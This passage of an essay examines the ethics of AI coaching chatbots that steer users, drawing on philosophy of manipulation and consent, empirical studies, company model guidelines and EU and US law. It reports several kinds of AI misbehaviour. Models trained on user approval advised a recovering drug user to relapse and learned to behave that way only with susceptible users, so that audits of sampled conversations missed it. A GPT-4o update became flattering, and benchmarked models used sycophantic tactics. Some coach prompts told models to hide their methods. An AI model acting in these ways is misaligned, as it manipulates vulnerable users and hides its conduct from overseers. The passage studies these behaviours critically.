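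The company or organisation that runs a chatbot usually chooses the chatbot's goal, and somebody pays that operator. Suppose an app earns more the longer people use it. A lonely user wants company, and the app satisfies that present wish by chatting with her every evening. Ringing her brother might do more for the life she would choose on reflection, but it earns the company nothing. Compassion would stop a manager from knowingly choosing the revenue, but it wouldn't stop a team that sincerely believed nightly chats were good for her, which is easy to believe about one's own product.

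An employer's stress coach raises a different problem. Suppose a hospital offers one to a nurse who can't sleep, and it suggests breathing exercises, less coffee and an earlier bedtime. She wants to sleep and agrees to each of these. But the coach's target behaviours don't include asking for fewer night shifts, so it implicitly treats a problem with the rota as a problem with her habits, even though nobody has distorted her view of coffee.

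Coaching provided by a health insurer may be the hardest case to judge. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to have a knee operation that her insurer would pay for, and the insurer's health coach draws out her reasons to wait. She is afraid of the anaesthetic, and physiotherapy has helped a little. These reasons are her own, waiting may well be sensible, and the insurer's doctors may honestly recommend it, but waiting also saves the insurer money. Checking for respect for her wishes and for good intentions would not reveal a problem. A regulator could ask whether the coach draws out reasons to wait just as readily when waiting costs the insurer more.

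Patricia Greenspan's view of manipulation helps explain what would be wrong with a coach that served someone else's goals. According to the encyclopedia's summary, she thinks that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. We expect a car dealer to want a sale and listen accordingly, but we expect a coach to be on our side. An insurer that uses a coach to cut its costs takes advantage of that expectation, even if the user would have chosen to wait anyway.

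### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Conversations can also change what people want even when no operator intends it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, the longest of which followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. OpenAI collaborated on this study and supplied the conversation data. Participants were randomly assigned daily prompts about personal matters, daily prompts about other matters, or no set topic. Before and after the 28 days, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both AI and a person.

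| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study assigned topics at random, so it is good evidence that talking about personal matters moved people towards AI more than talking about other things. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the analysis adjusted for that. The evidence about turning away from people is a little weaker, since only the personal group differed clearly from the non-personal one.

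Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so there is no comparison with a month without it. The study also recorded what people said they would choose but didn't check whether they called their friends less. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or were excluded, mostly for missing tasks or surveys, and those who finished the month may have been more inclined to like ChatGPT.

The change was not necessarily bad for them. Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that part of it was learning. People spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either a stranger or an AI, both given the same instructions to be supportive. Those who talked to the AI rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected, and 70.1% of them would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked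 to a stranger. If they had underestimated the AI, their beliefs became more accurate, and the ideal-deviation account gives no reason to object to that.

People who had asked for a human listener but been given an AI also became more likely to choose an AI in future, even though they enjoyed the conversation no more than people who had talked to a stranger. Their new preference can't be used to defend the chatbot, because the conversation produced it. It would be more informative to ask whether they wanted to confide in people less over the next few years.

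In the 28-day study, the people whose feelings ChatGPT validated most often were the most likely to choose AI at the end. The odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. Validation may not have been the cause, because people who brought more problems to ChatGPT would have received more validation, and they may already have been coming to like AI more.

Shi and colleagues propose that a chatbot should notice emotional conversations and encourage users to contact other people as well. This would steer users towards a goal that many of them had never stated, even if it seems like good advice. Any defence of it therefore has to rest on users' considered goals, which the chatbot or its designers would partly have to guess.

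### Training on approval

Developers can unintentionally make a system favour the user's present wish over everything else by training it on whether users like its replies. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues demonstrated this by training small language models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, using approval from simulated users as the reward. In one conversation, a model told a user who was trying to stay off methamphetamine to take a small hit to get through the week. The training rewarded the model for siding with his desire for the drug that day over his stated wish to stay clean.

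Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to such replies, models could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations might therefore have seen nothing wrong. The experiment showed that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often commercial training does, because the users were simulated and developers of real products combine approval with other rewards and safety checks.

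In April 2025 a milder form of the problem appeared in a real product, when an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had also changed several other things at the same time, so the episode is consistent with the 2024 result but doesn't establish that the ratings were the cause.

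Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure such behaviour in *CogManip*, which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 invented situations each. In each situation, the model acted as the assistant and talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a user with a set personality and particular weaknesses. GPT-4o then scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics, and human annotators scored a smaller set.

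One kind of sycophancy, defined in this benchmark as winning trust by catering to the user too much, was among the three most common tactics, with an average above 3. It was especially common when users wanted emotional support. Flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. These models rarely pressured users to give up a belief, and much more often told them what they wanted to hear.

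The effect of all this agreement on users is less clear. Yue and colleagues had the judge estimate how well each simulated user kept an independent view. Independence tended to be lower where assistants encouraged dependence more (a correlation of −0.73), but its link to the common kind of sycophancy was weak (−0.33). However, GPT-4o both simulated the users and judged their independence, and a lonely person may resist flattery less well than a simulated user.

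The benchmark also can't measure whether agreeing with a user served the wrong goal. If a user says that she deserves an evening off and she does, agreeing with her is correct. To find out, researchers would need users who state a goal early in the conversation and later want something incompatible with it, as the smoker did between Sunday and Tuesday.

The scores reflect the models' instructions as well as their habits. Each assistant in the benchmark had a main objective in an instruction that the user couldn't see. When Yue and colleagues varied the instructions given to DeepSeek-V3.2, both harmful and benign ones considerably changed its use of manipulative tactics. An operator who writes such an instruction can therefore strongly influence whose goals the conversation serves.

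## Whether agreeing to be influenced changes the verdict

The woman with five reasons to smoke and five to stop asked a coach to help her stop, but she never asked it to leave out the week when she frightened her son. Suppose its opening message had warned her that it would do this sort of thing, and she had tapped "OK". Whether her agreement would make the omission acceptable, as many people would think, depends on what she agreed to and on how agreeing to an influence can affect whether it is acceptable.

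### Agreeing to a goal, a method and a moment

When a smoker picks "stop smoking" from an AI coach's menu, she consents to a goal. She consents to a method if the coach tells her, "I'll ask mostly about your reasons for stopping and repeat those back to you, and I'll say less about your reasons for smoking," and she accepts. She consents to one use of that method if, when she mentions her weight one evening, the coach asks whether she would rather talk about that or return to her reasons for stopping.

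A user who agrees to a goal has not thereby agreed to the means, just as a patient who wants to be free of pain has not agreed to hypnosis. If she agrees to a method, her agreement covers uses she may not foresee. On the first day she might have imagined the coach skipping over her cigarette breaks, but not over her son. Asking her every time would avoid this, but it would be tiresome and would spoil some kinds of help. Greenspan gives the example of cheering up a friend by drawing attention to the good things in his life. A melancholy person may want to dwell on his misfortunes, so explaining the plan could defeat it. A sensible coach would probably describe its method at the start and ask again before something important, such as the user setting a date to quit.

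The user also has to understand the description she agrees to. Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, points out that a 14-year-old who clicks through terms of service has consented in form but not in substance. Much the same is true of an adult who scrolls past the words "evidence-based motivational techniques" and agrees without learning that the coach will be one-sided.

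Suppose the coach asks after three weeks whether she is happy to continue in the same way, and she says yes. By then the coach has helped form the wishes behind her answer. Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, discusses a harder version of this problem, in which unjust social pressure formed the preferences. Someone whose family punished every selfish wish may sincerely want to give you an ornament, and it would still be wrong to take it. But Pettigrew also describes Holt, who gives in to pressure to have a child, spends years attending to the child, and comes to value being a parent. Holt can fully consent to having another. Pettigrew thinks the difference lies in how much room each process leaves people to make up their own minds, and what resources it gives them to do so.

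The argument doesn't apply directly to the smoker, because nobody has treated her unjustly, but the comparison is useful. The coach changed her by getting her to attend to her own life, which is roughly what happened to Holt. But Holt had to attend to all of parenthood, including the dull parts, while the coach kept returning the smoker's attention to one side. This makes the smoker a little like another of Pettigrew's characters, who agrees to dangerous surgery after growing up in a society that taught only that unproductive lives are worthless. The smoker's agreement would count for more if the coach first showed her all ten of her reasons.

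### What consent does to an act

If you give me an ornament, your consent means that my taking it isn't theft at all, not even permissible theft. A boxer's agreement to fight makes it permissible to punch him, but a punch that knocks him out is still a knockout. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that waives a right. Both the giver and the boxer waive a right, but only the giver's consent changes what we would call the act.

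On the broadest bypass reading, nonrational influence is still manipulation when the person has consented to it, though it may no longer be wrong. Repeating the woman's reasons for stopping moves her by the same route whether or not she agreed to it. Similarly, a boxer who agrees to a fight still gets hit, but the agreement can make hitting him permissible.

If manipulation has to be hidden, a client's consent seems to stop a coach's influence from being manipulation, but only because she has been told about the influence, not because she agreed to it. A coach could tell her how it slants its advice, hear her object, and continue anyway. On this reading, its influence wouldn't be manipulation because it isn't hidden, although she would have an obvious complaint.

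On the ideal-deviation account, neither telling her about the influence nor getting her agreement matters in itself. If the conversation leaves her paying too little attention to what happened with her son, her attention falls short of the ideal even if she consented. Consent can still help indirectly, because someone who knows a summary is one-sided is less likely to mistake it for a complete one.

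People who ask to be misled are a problem for this account. A runner might ask her trainer to psych her up before a race and end up believing that she can't lose. The belief is false and the trainer meant to produce it, but it would be odd to say that he had manipulated her. Barnhill could answer that overconfidence before a race is typically good for a runner. Simpler versions of the account still imply that the trainer manipulated her, and that her request at most excuses it.

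Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, distinguishes exceptions, which are justifications that outweigh a moral objection, from exemptions, which undercut it. If a smoker's consent to being influenced exempts an AI coach, the developer no longer has a reason to look for a more even-handed method that works as well.

### Which right would she be waiving?

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) rejects the usual view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses a person's reasoning. Her alternative, the Reductive View, is that manipulation wrongs people only when it infringes some other right they have against interference.

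Gibert's cases, as Parmer reports them, come largely from sales, negotiation, law and games. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until he starts taking foolish risks. Both targets reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither has been wronged even slightly.

On the Reductive View, the woman's consent to the quit-coach's method hardly matters. The coach didn't lie to her, and it kept her secrets. Unless it infringed some other right, it didn't wrong her, even if it never mentioned its method, and there was no right for her to waive. Her consent would matter only if another right were at stake, such as a right not to be misled by a summary that seems complete.

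But it is hard to know whether she has such a right. Parmer discusses a case in which Molly truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of which rights we have, and doubts that any such theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them. The coach also selects truths for their effect, so Gibert's view gives no clear verdict on the coach until someone says when selecting truths infringes a right.

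A bypass theorist can accept Gibert's framework and add a right to its list. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, Thomas Douglas argues that we have a right against mental interference. It protects us from actions that significantly change our mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change. Subliminal images and conditioning can infringe it. Douglas supports the right by appealing to cases and to the idea that people own themselves, so his argument for it doesn't depend on a theory of manipulation. If this right exists, Gibert can be correct that manipulation is wrong because it infringes a right, and the bypass theorist can be correct that the right infringed is the one against mental interference.

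It is less clear that a conversation about smoking would infringe Douglas's right. The coach's questions depend on reasons the smoker really has, but it repeats those reasons regardless of how good they are. A calm tone may be even less sensitive to reasons, since it could soothe someone during a gas leak. The right might therefore count more heavily against the soothing voice than against the slanted questions, though most people would rank them the other way round. Both may be exempt, because the right covers only significant changes.

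People can waive a right against mental interference, just as patients waive a right against being cut open. On this view, a coach whose client has consented would still bypass her reasoning, but with her permission. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025), in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, note that the requirement of valid consent is discussed much less for psychological interventions than for bodily ones.

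Gibert argues against explaining her cases by waivers. If people who enter a negotiation waive a right against having their reasoning made worse, then any tactic that worsens it should be permissible. But she thinks that playing on a negotiator's ego is permissible, while bringing up something so shameful that he can't bargain properly is wrong. The waiver would have to cover only the tactics that infringe no other right, which looks too convenient.

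Parmer replies that waivers are always selective in this way. Letting you into my house doesn't give you permission to break the door. The shamed negotiator can complain that someone invaded his privacy, but not that they manipulated him.

That works for negotiation, but it would give a coach too much freedom. Suppose the woman agreed to selective questions, and the coach also began flattering her, or asked every evening how her son would remember her. The coach would not be lying or revealing secrets, so if she had waived any complaint of manipulation as such, she would have little left to object to. Surely she agreed only to the method the coach described, just as a patient who accepts an injection hasn't accepted gas. This also answers Gibert's puzzle, since the waiver covers only that method.

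For the bypass theorist, the client must also reach her consent by reasoning. If a coach used selective questions to get her to agree to selective questions, her consent would not justify them. Miller and Rollnick seem to recognize this danger, since they call it unethical to use motivational interviewing to obtain consent to research. The request for permission should therefore set out both sides, even if the coaching itself is one-sided.

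### The licence that comes with a role

Most people who influence us for our own good never ask for our written consent. Greenspan mentions teachers who hide their doubts about a subject and show more enthusiasm than they feel to keep beginners interested. She thinks their role gives them some licence to do this.

Greenspan thinks that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it is unfair. The manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over another person's choice, which she compares to price-fixing. The influence is no longer unfair if we set up the arrangement ourselves, as when we expect a friend to cheer us up. On this view, signing up with a quit-coach may give it permission to encourage one side without asking about each question.

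The permission covers only the purpose for which it was given. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses's crew mutinies while he is tied to the mast to listen to the sirens. Ulysses gave the crew power over him only to get the ship past the sirens. A quit-coach that used its user's trust to sell vaping products would likewise exceed the permission it was given.

A role can license influence only if people know what the role involves. People know from experience what teachers and friends do, but coaching chatbots are new, and someone who mentions a cigarette while asking a general-purpose chatbot for a recipe has not given it a role in their smoking. Dutta Roy makes a related point about medicine, where ethical rules usually assume a competent patient who consents to a defined treatment with known risks. A conversation with a chatbot may include no such moment of consent, and the chatbot's designers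 made the important decisions long before it began. Until people know what to expect from these chatbots, developers have good reason to state explicitly what the role involves.

Greenspan thinks an influence can violate your autonomy even when you know about it. She describes an administrator who always raises serious matters just before your class, looking agitated. After a while you catch on and learn to put off your answer, but some of the agitation still gets through to you. You never agreed to this, and she thinks he has violated your autonomy even though you know what he is doing.

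Another of her examples is a boss who presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to something worse. The employees can tell what he is doing, but they have to talk as if he were doing them a favour, so they can't discuss it openly. Yang and colleagues' prompt has a similar effect because it forbids the model to mention its techniques. A client who asked, "Why do you keep bringing up my father?" could not get an honest explanation. On Greenspan's view, that rule may be worse than the selective questions, because it stops the client from negotiating over the method. A client could still negotiate with a coach that explained its methods when asked and changed them on request.

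### Thirteen people and their steps

Explaining a method does little to help users notice it if they can't tell when the coach is using it. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three WhatsApp coaches that encouraged people to walk more. All three ran on GPT-4o and asked the same check-in questions. One was instructed not to show empathy. The standard version had ordinary instructions to be empathetic. The third looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and chose among replies in proportions taken from a study of how health professionals answer such remarks.

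Participants talked to a coach every two days for six weeks and changed versions each week. After each conversation they reported their average step count for the previous two days. Thirty-three people started, and Li and colleagues analysed the 13 who supplied good data.

| Version | Average steps | Average change within a week | Intention to follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-empathetic | 4,741 | −95.7 | 4.36 |
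| Standard | 5,217 | +81.9 | 4.33 |
| Empathetic | 4,885 | +98.7 | 4.23 |

Many participants didn't notice that the versions differed in empathy, and some rated the non-empathetic coach as the most empathetic. Yet when a language model scored the conversations for empathy, the non-empathetic version scored clearly lower. Li and colleagues conclude that a warm style can influence people who don't consciously notice it.

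The step counts are very weak evidence for that. The best and worst weekly changes differ by 194 steps, or about two minutes' walking, and the margins reported around the three averages range from 824 to 1,346 steps. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Steps rose over the six weeks whichever version people had. Participants also counted their own steps, and most participants were young women.

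Li and colleagues found that people's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, improved faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. Both results were barely significant (p = 0.031 and 0.047), and the study tested many outcomes. If the effect on intention is real, it is less than half a point on a five-point scale over six weeks. Fewer people dropped out while using the empathetic version, but the percentages correspond to three people out of 18, against nine for the non-empathetic one, and a split like that isn't unusual by chance. The study gives much stronger support to the claim that people can fail to notice a difference in tone than to the claim that the difference changed what they did.

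The study by Li and colleagues is also a good example of consent to a goal without consent to a method. They write that users should "desire and consent to be nudged", and they recruited only inactive people who wanted to be more active. They also asked participants beforehand whether they would prefer a more direct coach or a more empathetic one, and only two of the 13 leaned towards empathy. Even so, they recommend building in empathy wherever motivation is crucial. A developer who followed that advice would give many users a style they had said they didn't want, because it was effective.

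One participant felt "pressured to do something because it will ask me again". Another was afraid that criticism would make the chatbot angry. Both noticed an influence that nobody had told them about, and neither influence came from the difference the study was designed to test.

### Influence that survives being announced

Developers have a motive to hide an influence that stops working once people know about it. If it keeps working, they can be honest about it without losing the effect, but telling users may not give them much control.

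In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether a preselected option still influences people who have been told about its effect. They asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. They told some participants before they chose that people tend to keep whatever a form has preselected. They told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The preselected option still had an effect.

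Medicine has a similar example. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome and told them the pills contained no drug. After three weeks, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got the same attention but no pills. The 80 patients judged their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so some may have reported relief to please the researchers. The researchers had also told them that placebos can help, which gave them a reason of sorts to expect relief.

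These results make it plausible that an honest quit-coach would still work, although ticking a form and taking a pill are not much like a conversation. A calm voice would probably still help after the coach explains why it is speaking slowly, because the explanation doesn't change the voice. Unfounded encouragement might not, because telling people that the coach will say "You can do it" whatever the evidence is likely to make the phrase less convincing.

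Telling people that they are talking to a machine is a much smaller disclosure, and it may not even make them more careful. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites an experiment in which some users still took a chatbot for a human after it had identified itself as a chatbot, as well as evidence that such labels can deepen people's trust in a system. Krook sees the danger in a long run of seemingly insignificant conversations that gradually reinforce a user's low mood. This can happen even to someone who knows they are talking to a machine.

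A developer could easily test a fuller disclosure. Half the users of a quit-smoking coach would see a plain description of its slant, the other half would see the usual greeting, and the developer would compare how many in each group had stopped smoking six months later. If the quit rates were similar, the developer would have no good excuse for leaving the description out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

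Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. It allows Claude to influence people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments, and by appealing to their emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass rational agency.

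The accuracy and relevance conditions are close to the ideal-deviation account, while the ban on bypassing rational agency comes from the rival account. Anthropic also forbids deception by selective emphasis, but only when it is meant to create a false impression. It would therefore be acceptable to dwell on the smoker's cough, which is real and matters to his decision, but not to give a summary that left him thinking he had hardly any reason to smoke.

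The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. A coach could easily say, "I'll ask mostly about your reasons for stopping." It is harder to imagine one saying that it mentions the other reasons to avoid sounding insincere, which is roughly what Jha and colleagues' prompt told the models to do. The disclosure test is a good way to catch this kind of influence, but it doesn't require the user's agreement. It also relies on embarrassment, so a developer who saw nothing wrong with shaming people could pass it.

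OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The versions published in 2025 prohibit the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. They list psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selective emphasis or omission among the ways of steering.

A quit-coach uses selective emphasis, but the agenda isn't the model's, because the smoker chose the goal and the developer chose the method. Read literally, the rule would forbid a model from slipping reasons for quitting into a conversation about something else but would allow the quit-coach. This focus on whose agenda is being pursued is closer to Greenspan's concern with who set the terms than to either of the main accounts of manipulation. It also means that the rule offers little guidance on a user who shares the goal but knows nothing about the method.

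### The European ban and its exception for treatment

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Under Article 5, a system is unlawful if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
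- It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's reference to subliminal techniques resembles the strictest bypass account, and its reference to impaired decisions is closer to the ideal-deviation account, at least in Hanna's version. But the Act also requires significant harm, which neither account does.

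The quit-coach would almost certainly be lawful, because stopping smoking isn't a significant harm, even if the smoker would not otherwise have decided to stop and the slanted questions left him less well informed. In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission discusses nearly the same case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the lasting benefit to health outweighs any temporary discomfort from quitting.

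Even a clear bypass of reason can be lawful if it benefits people. A tobacco company's chatbot that drew out a user's reasons for smoking in the same way would be much more likely to break the law, although the two are equivalent under the bypass account.

Under Recital 29 in the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards. Explicit consent is the recital's example of such a requirement. This protects a clinic's chatbot better than a wellness app, which usually isn't providing medical treatment, so the app's provider has to rely on the absence of harm instead.

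A separate rule in Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A public product that followed Yang and colleagues' instruction to hide this fact from clients would break that rule. Article 50 does not require a coach to disclose its slant.

### American state laws

Several American states passed laws in 2025 that bear on therapeutic chatbots, and they treat consent very differently. Illinois passed the strictest, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. A client's consent doesn't lift either restriction. Licensed therapists may use AI for supporting tasks, but they need written consent if they record or transcribe sessions for this purpose. Accepting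 general terms of use doesn't count as consent under the act, which puts Dutta Roy's point about form and substance into law.

Like Greenspan's, the Illinois approach concerns who may hold a role that carries power over other people's minds. Whether it covers the quit-coach depends on whether helping someone stop smoking is therapy or self-help. The law counts services that improve behavioural health as therapy, but exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A coach that followed motivational interviewing closely and said so in its advertising would risk being covered by the law.

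Nevada bars companies from representing that their AI can provide mental health care. This rule resembles the ideal-deviation account because it targets a false belief about what the product is, but it does not address the conversation itself.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts how they can use people's data and advertise during conversations. California and New York have disclosure rules for companion chatbots, which are built to keep up a relationship with the user. California requires the operator to say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, while New York requires this disclosure at the start and at regular intervals. These disclosure rules are closest to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, but they don't require operators to reveal how the chatbot influences the user.

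Dutta Roy, who works on AI at the health company Kaiser Permanente, thinks that adults need to be told clearly that they are talking to a machine and how the operator will protect their intimate data from other uses. Dutta Roy would also have regulators sort mental health chatbots by function, from journaling to therapy-like treatment, and ask for more evidence and oversight the closer a chatbot comes to treatment. That would probably demand more of the quit-coach than Utah does. But a smoker who received both disclosures would still not know that the coach had instructions to pass over his quiet ten minutes.
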